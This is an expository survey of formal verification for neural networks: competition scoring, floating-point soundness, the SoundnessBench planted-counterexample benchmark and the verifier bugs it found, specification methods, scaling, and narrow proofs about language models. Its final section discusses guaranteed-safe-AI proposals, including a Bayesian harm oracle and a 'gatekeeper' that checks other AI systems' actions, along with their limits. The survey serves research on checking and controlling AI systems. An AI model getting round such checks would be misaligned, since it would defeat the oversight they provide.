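The small network satisfies the specification y ≤ 1. One tool could prove this while another submits the input (1, 0), where y is exactly 1. With a tolerance of 10^−6, the organisers accept any input whose output is above 0.999999, so they would accept this one as a counterexample.

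Both tools are right, but about different queries. The first showed that y never exceeds 1, and the second that y can exceed 0.999999. The organisers then have to either penalise a correct proof or accept two contradictory answers to what is supposed to be the same question. Ladner and colleagues give this as the reason for changing the rule in 2026. The new procedure has four steps:

1. The submitted input must meet the input condition exactly.
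2. The organisers run the network on that input in a fixed environment, using version 1.26.0 of the program ONNX Runtime on an ordinary processor.
3. If the resulting output breaks the specification exactly, the counterexample is correct, and any tool that answered "unsatisfiable" is wrong.
4. If the output misses by at most 10^−4, the counterexample goes into a separate class. It still earns full points, but the organisers can't use it to penalise other tools.

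In the example, (1, 0) would fall into the separate class, and the proof would stand. Both tools would still earn points for their contradictory answers, but the new rule stops a near miss from counting as evidence against a proof. This is probably why the organisers could accept a tolerance 100 times wider than the one they tried in 2025.

Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that the rule is a compromise. The reference program also rounds its results, so a counterexample very close to the limit might change class in another environment. Fixing the software version makes the scoring repeatable, but a counterexample that passes is certain to work only in that environment. Kaulen and colleagues suggest research on counterexamples that work across different hardware.

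SobolBox had only two errors in 2026, and CORA and α,β-CROWN had one each. ACT had 10, SuperSimple 14 and nnenum 58, all well below the totals for NeuralSAT and Agate given earlier. The benchmarks and tools had changed since 2025, so SobolBox's improvement can't be attributed entirely to the new rule.

Five tools had no errors, including PyRAT and the AI-written Vibecheck. This is encouraging, but unless a benchmark has known answers, as SAT ReLU does, the organisers can detect a false "unsatisfiable" only if another tool finds a valid counterexample.

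### Verifying the program itself

One response is to verify the program that runs instead of the formula behind it. Software verifiers, which look for bugs in ordinary code, can follow the exact rounding rules of each operation. Manino and colleagues tested eight of them on 912 C programs, ranging from single activation functions to whole networks with up to 170,000 parameters. The C code specifies much that an ONNX file leaves open, such as the order of additions.

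They made sure they knew the correct verdict for every program. For the mathematical functions, they checked each property against every possible 32-bit input. They wrote 58 properties that hold for functions such as cosine and exponential on real numbers, and found that only 42 hold in single precision. For larger programs, they often built the network so that they knew the answer in advance.

On average, the tools gave a correct verdict on 11% of the programs, an incorrect one on 3%, and none on the rest, so about one in five of their verdicts was wrong. They could not reliably check more than one layer at a time. Some of the trouble seemed to come from C's mathematical library, which the tools did not fully support and whose functions can behave differently across systems. But supplying explicit code for functions such as tanh hardly improved the results.

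Exact rounding is hard to encode because the encoding has to describe individual binary digits, whereas an addition on real numbers is part of a single linear equation. *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings* (2026) explains that in fixed-point arithmetic, where every number has the same number of digits after the point, each digit of a sum depends only on the matching digits of the two numbers and a carry. In floating-point arithmetic, the computer must first align the two numbers, and how far it shifts them depends on their sizes.

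The same paper places verification for floating-point formats with a fixed range of exponents in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. This is only an upper bound. For a particular format and a fixed order of operations, a counterexample is still easy to check by running the program, so finding one remains in NP. The practical obstacle is the size of the encoding.

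Software verifiers may improve. Most of the tools did much better between 2023 and 2024, after Manino and colleagues released an earlier version of their test set. The second version has had a smaller effect so far.

Another option is to deploy networks that are easier to describe exactly. Szász and colleagues give the example of fixed-point arithmetic, which lets designers limit the rounding error and makes it possible to verify the deployed network soundly. Binarized networks also avoid much of the problem because they mostly add whole numbers, and the order of the additions doesn't affect the sum as long as it fits in memory.

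### Allowing for the error, or declaring it

A verifier can also keep the real-number formula and calculate how far the program's output might differ from it. In TorchLean, George and colleagues treat each operation as an exact calculation followed by rounding, and combine the largest possible errors across the network. They also provide a digit-by-digit model of single-precision arithmetic, including special values such as infinity. They had to write this model in Lean because Lean's proof checker can't reason about the language's built-in floating-point numbers. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) addresses the same problem for robustness certificates.

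Some real-number proofs carry over to the program if the error is bounded. For inputs that the crude computer can store exactly, its output on the small network is within 0.005 of the true value. The true value is at most 1, so the computed output is at most 1.005, and specification B, y ≤ 1.2, also holds on that computer.

The same idea works for counterexamples. If a solver looks for y ≥ 0.81 instead of y > 0.8, any input it returns will also break specification A on the crude computer, provided the computer can store that input exactly. This approach can't settle specifications that the network meets or breaks by less than the worst-case limit on the error. In a deep network, that limit may be much larger than the errors that actually occur, which leaves more specifications unsettled.

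VNN-LIB 2.0 takes a more modest step by requiring every query to declare its number types. If the variables have the type float32, the query concerns the model's single-precision arithmetic. Declaring them as real explicitly allows the solver to analyze the network on real numbers, and the writer accepts that the result may be unsound for the deployed program. A query that uses real can't use any other number type.

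The declared number type can change the correct answer. Suppose we query a solver for two inputs between which SoftSign falls as its input rises. The query is unsatisfiable with real numbers but satisfiable with float32, as the example near 15 shows.

Roy and colleagues included the real type to avoid declaring existing solvers incompatible with the standard. They hope this will ease a gradual move towards sound floating-point verification. For now, even a float32 query lacks a fully precise meaning, because it depends on ONNX operations whose meaning is not fully precise. A working group formed in 2024 to define part of ONNX formally, but it has not announced a release date.

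### Planting counterexamples to test verifiers

A verifier can also be wrong about the formula because its own code has a bug. A false "unsatisfiable" is especially hard to notice.

In the 2023 competition, for example, Marabou reported proofs for 100% of a set of queries about vision transformers, which are image classifiers built from attention layers. No participant found a counterexample to any of the queries, so no other result contradicted Marabou's. *SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024) reports that the proofs were later found to be unsound because of problems with an external solver. The same doubt applies to ACT's perfect score on a similar benchmark in 2026.

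Zhou and colleagues built SoundnessBench to expose errors like Marabou's. It contains 26 networks with nine architectures, including convolutional networks and small vision transformers. For each network, they generated 20 random inputs and gave each a random label. For 10 of them, they chose a nearby point and trained the network to misclassify it. The other 10 had no planted counterexample, so that developers couldn't assume every query was satisfiable.

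The training had two conflicting goals. The network had to misclassify the planted points, but it also had to classify the inputs around them correctly, or an ordinary attack would find the counterexamples. Zhou and colleagues used two techniques to reconcile these goals:

- **A small margin.** The training stopped pushing once the wrong class led by 0.01. A larger lead would have made the planted points easier for attacks to find.
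- **A memory of past attacks.** In every round, an attack looked for other misclassified inputs, and the training corrected them. Correcting new ones tended to undo earlier corrections, so the training also reused the inputs from the last 300 rounds.

Both techniques were important. In tests on four settings of one architecture, an average of 5.8 to 10 of the 10 planted counterexamples stayed hidden with the small margin, and at most 1.2 without it. None stayed hidden when the training used only the latest attack.

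Zhou and colleagues then attacked the finished networks much harder, using projected gradient descent with 5,000 steps from each of 1,000 starting points, and AutoAttack, which combines several kinds of attack. They kept only the planted counterexamples that both attacks missed, which left 206 of the original 260.

These counterexamples occupy very small regions. In one network with 25 inputs, each input could change by up to 0.5, but the planted counterexamples were on average 0.00026 away from an input that the network classified correctly. If the misclassified region were a box that extended this far in every direction, it would fill about one part in 10^82 of the permitted inputs, and random sampling would almost certainly miss it.

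### The bugs that the benchmark exposed

Zhou and colleagues gave α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT, PyRAT and two versions of Marabou 100 seconds per query. On 21 of the 26 networks, no tool reported a proof of a specification that had a planted counterexample. The table shows the number of false proofs on the other five. Where there are two numbers, the first is for splitting on activations and the second for splitting on inputs.

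| Network | Planted counterexamples | α,β-CROWN | NeuralSAT | Marabou, 2023 version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average pooling, 75 inputs | 1 | 1 / 1 | 1 / 1 | 0 |
| Average pooling, 25 inputs | 9 | 9 / 6 | 9 / 3 | 0 |
| Tanh, 75 inputs | 10 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 10 |
| Vision transformer, 25 inputs | 10 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 9 |
| Vision transformer, 75 inputs | 10 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 10 |

PyRAT and the 2024 version of Marabou gave no false proofs, but neither could handle the vision transformers.

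The errors of α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT both came from auto_LiRPA, a library they used to compute bounds. It handled average pooling layers incorrectly. This kind of layer averages the values in a small window, then moves the window along and repeats. The library always moved the window by exactly its own width. If the network used a different step, the library computed bounds for a network other than the one it was given, without any warning. Its developers used the test cases to fix the bug, and both verifiers have adopted the correction.

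This was a mistake in translating the network, not in searching for a counterexample. It also shows that agreement between tools can be weak evidence that a verdict is correct. α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT have different developers and search methods, but on pooling layers they could both return the same wrong verdict.

Marabou's false proofs remain unexplained, though its developers suspect a bug in how it works with the part of Gurobi that handles quadratic problems. A solver-based verifier relies on a large external program that the verifier's developers may not be able to inspect when something goes wrong.

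SoundnessBench also shows that an encoding doesn't guarantee that a verifier will find a counterexample in the time allowed. A complete verifier can in principle find every counterexample on a ReLU network, including those that attacks miss, but the tools rarely found the planted ones within 100 seconds. On the convolutional ReLU networks without pooling, no tool found more than 4% on average for any architecture. The highest average was 65%, by α,β-CROWN on two sigmoid networks, one of which had only one planted counterexample. For most of the other planted counterexamples, the tools reached no verdict.

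The benchmark detects only fairly serious faults. Zhou and colleagues measured this by introducing faults into α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT and testing them on four of the networks. They had to shrink the tools' bounds by at least 26%, and on one network by about half, before either tool gave a false proof. They also made the tools ignore a random share of the new cases after each split, and no false proof appeared until this share reached 38%.

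### Using runs of the network to check a verifier

Rounding and bugs affect the three views differently. An attack that runs the deployed program doesn't need a description of how the program rounds or how its pooling windows move, because any failure it finds has actually happened. Szász and colleagues add that the search must use the deployed implementation. The failed replays of 2025 show why, since a counterexample found on one machine may not work on another. A solver's counterexample is as reliable as an attack's once someone has confirmed it by running the deployed program.

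An "unsatisfiable" verdict has no equivalent check. One wrong rule for an operation can invalidate the verdict, whether a solver or a bounding tool produced it. Checking a proof certificate can reveal errors in the search, but a checker that starts from the same wrong description of a pooling layer will accept the proof.

Running the network can still reveal some of these errors. ACT runs the network on sample inputs and checks whether its internal values stay within the bounds that the tool has computed. Suppose a verifier computes an upper bound of 0.7 for z1 in the small network, as in the faulty encoding described earlier. A single run on (1, 0) gives z1 = 1, which shows that the bound is wrong.

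This is often easier than finding a counterexample, because a faulty bound may fail on ordinary inputs that satisfy the specification. Such a check would probably have caught the pooling bug if the windows' true averages fell outside the computed bounds on any sample. It can't detect a verifier that computes correct bounds but skips some cases.

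## Which specifications and which networks can be translated

Most of the specifications so far can be written as a few inequalities, and most of the networks were small by today's standards. Much of what people want from AI systems is hard to express as inequalities on a network's inputs, and many of these systems are too large or complicated for a verifier to analyse. Searching for counterexamples by running the network can work on large networks, but it still requires a precise specification.

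### Specification networks

The rule that a self-driving car should brake at a stop sign is hard to write as constraints on pixels. Xie, Kersting and Neider (2022) point out in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks* that the constraints would have to describe the position, shape and orientation of every possible stop sign.

They propose using another network, called a specification network, to stand in for the concept. Let f be the network that drives the car, and let g be a network trained only to say whether an image contains a stop sign. The specification is then

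if g(x) = "yes", then f(x) = "decelerate"

A solver can handle this in much the same way as two copies of one network. The query contains both f and g, with the same image as input, and is satisfiable if g outputs "yes" on some image where f doesn't brake. Xie and colleagues built a prototype on top of Marabou and tried it on networks for German traffic signs and handwritten digits.

A proof of this specification shows that f agrees with g, but not that the car brakes at every stop sign. If g fails to detect a sign half covered in snow, the specification doesn't apply to that image, and the car may drive on without violating it. The solver can also return random noise as a counterexample if g detects a stop sign in it, although no driver would brake for it. Xie and colleagues recommend training g on different data from f, and preferably with a different architecture, to make the two less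 likely to share mistakes. They also suggest that regulators or testing bodies could supply specification networks. That would settle whose definition of a stop sign to use, but g could still misclassify images.

Noise is a serious problem because camera images make up a tiny part of all possible pixel combinations, and a solver's search does not favour them. One could add a second specification network that recognises realistic images, and require f to brake only when both networks output "yes". But this network can make mistakes too, and a solver that searches every combination of pixels may well find images that the network misclassifies.

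### Boxes around sentences

Text raises a different difficulty because words, unlike pixel values, can't be changed by small amounts. The competition benchmark safeNLP avoids this problem by working with embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a sentence. Ladner and colleagues reproduce its designers' account of the method.

One of its two datasets deals with chatbot disclosure. EU legislation requires a chatbot to disclose that it isn't human when someone asks, so the chatbot has to recognise the question. The other dataset contains medical queries, where a chatbot's advice could do harm. For each sentence that the classifier should recognise, the designers

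1. generated variants with the same meaning by changing characters and words, and by having the language model Vicuna rephrase the sentence;
2. converted the variants into embeddings with another language model, Sentence-BERT;
3. drew the smallest box that contained all of these embeddings.

The specification requires the classifier to recognise every point in the box. The classifiers are tiny, with 30 inputs, 128 hidden ReLUs and about 4,000 parameters (weights and biases). In 2026, α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck each settled all 1,080 queries with a limit of 20 seconds per query, proving 418 specifications and finding counterexamples to the other 662. Other tools had trouble even with networks this small. NeuralSAT had 86 of its 94 errors that year on safeNLP, and nnenum had 54 of its 58 there.

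It's hard to say how worrying the 662 counterexamples are. Each is a list of 30 numbers, and there may be no sentence with that embedding. A box in 30 dimensions has about a billion corners, while the variants of one sentence are a few points inside it. The proofs may also miss real sentences, since someone could ask whether they are talking to a robot in words whose embedding lies outside the box. Sentence-BERT, which is far larger than the classifier, isn't part of the query, so the verifier can't check whether sentences with the same meaning get nearby embeddings.

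The designers suggest using verified classifiers to filter the inputs to larger language systems. A proof about the filter would cover the filter's decisions but not the larger system's outputs.

### Specifications in plain language

Another approach is to let people write specifications in ordinary sentences. Elboher, Peleg and colleagues (2026), in *Talking with Verifiers*, use the example "The bird is classified correctly even if its beak is occluded." The beak is in a different place in every photograph, so no fixed list of pixels will do. Their method builds a separate query for each photograph:

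1. A language model extracts the object ("bird beak") and the operation ("occlude").
2. An image model called Grounding DINO finds the object and draws a box around it.
3. The user approves or rejects the box. If the user rejects it, the result is "unknown".
4. A program generates an ordinary robustness query in which only the pixels inside the box may change.

An existing verifier can then settle the query without any modification.

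Elboher and colleagues tested the language step with Gemini 3 Flash and GPT 5 Mini, on specifications for a bird classifier and for a network that assesses credit risk. The models identified the right object in 85 to 98% of cases and the right operation in 95 to 100%. Finding the object in the photograph was much harder. The best single setting succeeded in 55% of cases, and a stricter one in only 23%. At least one setting found the object in 83% of cases, but someone would have to pick out the correct box. Elboher and colleagues also describe a version for audio specifications, such as detecting a siren over loud drilling, but haven't implemented its detection step.

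If the box is in the wrong place, the verifier can produce a valid proof that the network tolerates changes to the wrong part of the image, such as a patch of sky. The approval step should catch most mistakes of this kind, but smaller ones are easier to miss. For example, the paper translates applicants "younger than 50" as applicants aged at most 50. This is fairly harmless because a proof would cover everyone under 50 as well as 50-year-olds, though a counterexample aged exactly 50 would not violate the original sentence. A translation that left out some of the applicants in the original sentence could hide a real counterexample.

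In all three approaches, the verifier still works on a precise query, but people have to trust another model to connect that query to what they meant. Searches that run the network are affected just as much, because an attack that looks for images on which f and g disagree will be misled by the same errors in g.

### How large a network can be

Solvers and bounding tools also have to be able to process the network itself, and the 2026 competition gives a good idea of what they can handle. The table lists some of its benchmarks and how many queries α,β-CROWN settled in each.

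| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | What may change | Settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSNC-ReLU (drone control) | 275 | 6 | The state of the drone, within a region | 80 of 80 |
| safeNLP (sentences) | 4,000 | 30 | The embedding, within a box | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| ACAS Xu (collision avoidance) | 13,000 | 5 | Sensor readings, over wide ranges | 186 of 186 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | Every pixel, by up to 1/255 | 123 of 200 |
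| MetaRoom (indoor objects) | 466,000–7.4 million | 5,376 | The camera position, by about 0.01 mm, or its angle | 99 of 100 |
| TLL Verify Bench (lattice networks) | 17,000–67 million | 2 | Both inputs, from −2 to 2 | 32 of 32 |
| VGG-16 (photographs) | 138 million | 150,528 | From one pixel to all of them | 18 of 18 |

The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. VGG-16 has about 2,000 times as many parameters as the vision transformers, yet α,β-CROWN proved every VGG-16 specification and left 77 of the 200 transformer queries undecided.

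One reason is that even a weighted sum with a million weights is only one linear equation. The number of undecided ReLUs matters much more than the number of weights. If only one pixel of a photograph can change slightly, most of VGG-16's ReLUs are probably fixed. The transformers have only two or three layers, but the products and softmax in their attention layers make the bounds loose from the start.

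Zero weights can also inflate a network's parameter count. The lattice networks naturally consist of several separate paths, but their designer stacked these into ordinary layers so that more tools could read the networks. As a result, many of the weights are zero. The networks also have only two inputs, so a verifier can split the input ranges.

The size of the permitted change matters at least as much as the size of the network. A proof for MetaRoom covers camera movements of around a hundredth of a millimetre, far less than a robot's camera would move in normal use. Proofs can cover larger changes if designers train the network to make proofs easier, but this makes the network less accurate. Konstantin Kaulen trained networks of the same design to tolerate two sizes of change on a set of small colour images. The network trained for changes of up to 2/255 per pixel classified 84% of unaltered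 images correctly, and α,β-CROWN could also prove robustness for 66% of all images. For the network trained for changes of up to 8/255, these figures were 57% and 35%.

The Collins Aerospace benchmark has the most inputs, 1.2 million. Several tools solved all six of its queries, but all six had counterexamples, so the results include no proof that a property holds for a network with that many inputs.

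### Using several processors

More hardware can help with larger networks. Vorobyov and Ilyushin saved a lot of memory on very wide networks by splitting verification over two graphics processors, but their other experiments suggest that adding hardware won't be enough for complete verification.

The reason is the adjustable slopes that α,β-CROWN uses for its lower bounds. During branch and bound, the tool needs separate slopes for each case it processes, so their memory use grows with both the size of the network and the number of cases in a batch. In one small network for handwritten digits, the weights took up 1.5 megabytes, while the slopes took up about 1.5 gigabytes with 4,096 cases in a batch. Dividing the weights between two processors saved no memory here, and the overhead raised peak memory on each processor from 1,537 to 1,541 megabytes.

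They found the same pattern on a larger image classifier, with about 95 megabytes of weights and over 4 gigabytes of slopes. They conclude that future work should divide the slopes between processors. That would allow larger batches and larger networks, but it would not reduce the number of cases.

### Proofs about parts of a network

Some researchers have turned to smaller questions about what happens inside a network. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who try to work out how trained networks compute their answers, look for circuits, small parts of a network that account for a particular behaviour. They usually test a circuit by switching off everything else and checking on some examples that the output stays about the same. In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) use proofs instead of examples.

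Suppose someone believes that the first ReLU alone explains the behaviour of the earlier network y = h1 + h2. The proposed circuit keeps h1 and sets h2 to zero. To test this, the query includes both the network and the circuit, gives them the same input, and requires their outputs to differ by more than a threshold such as 0.01. If x1 lies between 0.6 and 1 and x2 between 0 and 0.4, the second ReLU is always inactive, so the outputs are identical and the query is unsatisfiable. Over the whole unit square, (0, 1) is a counterexample, because the network outputs 1 and the circuit outputs 0.

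Setting h2 to zero is somewhat arbitrary, since the rest of a real network is rarely inactive. Hadad and colleagues also check whether a circuit still works when the removed parts take any values they could reach on other inputs in a given region. In the small network, h2 can be anything from 0 to 1 over the whole square, so the circuit's output could be off by as much as 1.

People generally want the smallest circuit that works, but finding it can take a lot of queries. A simple method removes one component at a time and keeps going as long as the proof succeeds, but it can stop before it finds the smallest circuit. Suppose a network adds up three components, where the second and third always cancel out. Removing either one alone changes the output, so the method keeps both, although removing them together would not change it. Even guaranteeing that no single component can be removed may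 take a number of queries that grows with the square of the number of components.

Hadad and colleagues ran their method with α,β-CROWN on image networks. They report that circuits found by sampling could stop matching the network after extremely small changes to the input, while the circuits their method found were proven to match it across the whole input region. This proof is an advantage of encoding the network, but the method still faces the same limits on size and architecture as any other query.

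### What has been proved about language models

Language models combine most of these difficulties. They are transformers, most are far larger than the networks in the competition, and few of the things people want from them can be written as inequalities. There are also too many prompts to check one by one. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) allows about 10^90 sequences of just 20 tokens. Recent work therefore proves much narrower claims.

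*Towards Verifiable Transformers* (Somani, 2026) verifies a circuit that determines whether a model about the size of GPT-2 closes a quotation with a single or a double quotation mark. Somani first made the model easier to encode by replacing softmax and the activation function with piecewise-linear versions and, after training, removing layer normalisation. Somani then replaced attention heads in the circuit with short programs that select which earlier tokens to use.

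The finished circuit had three connections. For 1,280 fixed prompts, the verifier proved that

- the circuit always chose the correct quotation mark;
- irrelevant changes between related prompts didn't affect the choice;
- each of the three connections was necessary for at least one prompt;
- the choice stayed the same if every internal value just before the output step changed by up to 0.01.

Running the circuit on all 1,280 prompts would have been enough to check the first of these claims, apart from rounding. The last claim covers infinitely many cases but needs only a short calculation. Suppose the correct mark leads by 0.3, and the absolute differences between the two marks' output weights add up to 10. Changing each internal value by up to ε can then reduce the lead by at most 10ε, so the circuit still chooses the correct mark for any ε below 0.03. In the real circuit, the smallest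 such limit over all the prompts was 0.01515.

The proof applies only to the rebuilt circuit on those 1,280 prompts, not to the original model. Somani states both limits and reports a counterexample outside the set. For a similar task, choosing between square and curly brackets, the circuit was exact only when it included all 144 of the model's attention heads. Rebuilding can also leave the new program unused. In an early experiment, retraining restored the model's behaviour by bypassing the program, so Somani's final method freezes all other parameters.

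Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested whether GPT-2's attention heads keep focusing on the same token when the embeddings change slightly, without changing the model's weights. Their method uses the fact that attention weights always add up to 1. Suppose the bounds on three weights are 0.5 to 0.7, 0.3 to 0.5, and 0.2 to 0.4. Taken separately, these bounds allow the first and second weights to tie at 0.5. But the first and third add up to at least 0.7, so the second can be at most 0.3, and the first token always gets the most attention.

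They applied this to two heads in GPT-2's first layer that earlier researchers had both classified as spotting a repeated name. When the embeddings could change by up to 0.0005, one head provably kept its focus in all 60 test sentences and the other in about 2% of them. Ordinary inspection had not revealed this difference.

These changes are too small to turn one word into another. Zhang and colleagues calculate that, in the models they tested, a change of 0.001 to 0.002 is only 3 to 7% of the distance to the nearest alternative token. A user can't make such a change by typing, so the proofs help explain the model but don't protect against unusual prompts.

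Their results for several layers or the whole model are also weaker than the word "certified" suggests, and are closer to strong statistical evidence than to proofs. The method treats the layers as approximately linear, estimates the error from samples, and multiplies the estimate by 1.5 or 2 to be safe. Zhang and colleagues regard the results as sound and found no counterexamples in 450 tests, but a sampled estimate can miss the worst case even with a safety factor. The paper also gives a formula that guarantees a bound on the error, but the method uses the tighter sampled estimate in practice. On a larger version of GPT-2 with 355 million parameters, the method took about 45 minutes per example and certified 41% of cases, while attacks failed to find a violation in 91%.

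Language models that read text one token at a time and carry a summary forward pose a different problem. *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* (2026) tests how well verifiers can bound the effect of changing one token's embedding up to 1,024 positions before the model answers. On two older designs, GRU and LSTM, interval bounds became almost useless within 128 positions. The largest change they could prove harmless had typically shrunk to a thousandth or less of its value for the last token.

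For example, suppose the summary consists of two numbers, p and q, and each new token replaces them with 0.6p − 0.6q and 0.6p + 0.6q. Any disturbance shrinks by about 15% per step. But interval bounds don't account for the connection between p and q, so the computed disturbance grows by 20% per step. After 128 steps, the bound is more than ten billion times the original disturbance, though the actual disturbance has shrunk almost to zero.

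The same intervals worked much better on Mamba, a newer design in which each number in the summary is mainly a scaled copy of its previous value, without this mixing. Architecture can therefore make one model harder to verify than another of the same size. Zonotopes, which do track connections, did not fully solve the problem for the older designs. At 1,024 positions, they retained at least a tenth of the original limit for 24% of documents on the LSTM and for none on the GRU.

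None of these results applies to an ordinary language model answering freely worded questions. For now, the only way to find bad answers from such a model is to run it.

### Guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers nevertheless believe that formal proofs could secure much more general AI systems. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues, including Reluplex co-author Clark Barrett, propose AI systems with quantitative safety guarantees. Their approach requires a safety specification that states which effects on the world are acceptable, a world model that describes mathematically how the system's actions affect the world, and a verifier. The verifier must produce a certificate that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

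The earlier proof about the car in a crosswind is a small example. Its world model consists of the assumptions about the road, the sensor and the wind, and its specification is that the car stays on the road.

Critics doubt that anyone can supply a world model and a specification for a general system. Andrew Dickson, in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), argues that proofs are about symbols, and that the threats people worry about most involve parts of the world too complex to model accurately. Even in the car example, if the wind changes faster than the model allows, the car may leave the road although the proof contains no mistake. A general system's world model might have to predict how a new molecule affects the human body or how people respond to persuasion. The specification is no easier to write, because "serious harm" is much harder to define than a stop sign.

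Supporters reply that a guarantee can be useful without being absolute. It could bound the probability of harm, and the system could monitor whether the world model still fits. The car could measure the wind and, if it exceeds the limit, stop or hand over to a simpler controller.

Yoshua Bengio, another co-author of the proposal, has since worked with colleagues on what to do when nobody knows which world model is right. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024) proposes judging an action by the prediction of a model that is both plausible and dangerous. Suppose a calm-weather model has a 90% probability of being right and predicts a 0.1% chance of an accident, while a gusty-weather model has a 10% probability and predicts a 20% chance. The average risk is about 2%. The cautious method instead multiplies each model's probability by its predicted risk, picks the model with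 the largest product, which is the gusty one, and uses its 20% prediction. This is a sensible way to handle known uncertainties, but its guarantee depends on the true model being among those considered, which the critics doubt.

Verification may still be practical when an AI system is very large, because the system could propose a plan or write a small controller, and the verifier would only have to check the result. Safeguarded AI, a British research programme that Dalrymple set up, aimed to build a "gatekeeper" of this kind to check what other AI systems do. AI systems that write machine-checked proofs make this more realistic, because writing proofs used to be one of the most laborious parts. They can also help to write world models and specifications, but a proof checker can't check whether a definition of harm matches what people mean by it, so someone still has to read the definition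 and agree with it.

The critics therefore seem right about general-purpose systems, at least for now, and verifier speed is not the main obstacle. The proposal is more convincing where engineers already have good models and agreed limits. The power-grid benchmark ml4acopf is an example, because its specifications come from physical laws and equipment limits. α,β-CROWN settled 68 of its 69 queries in 2026. Its designers, however, acknowledge that the changes in electricity demand they allow don't exactly match physical laws.
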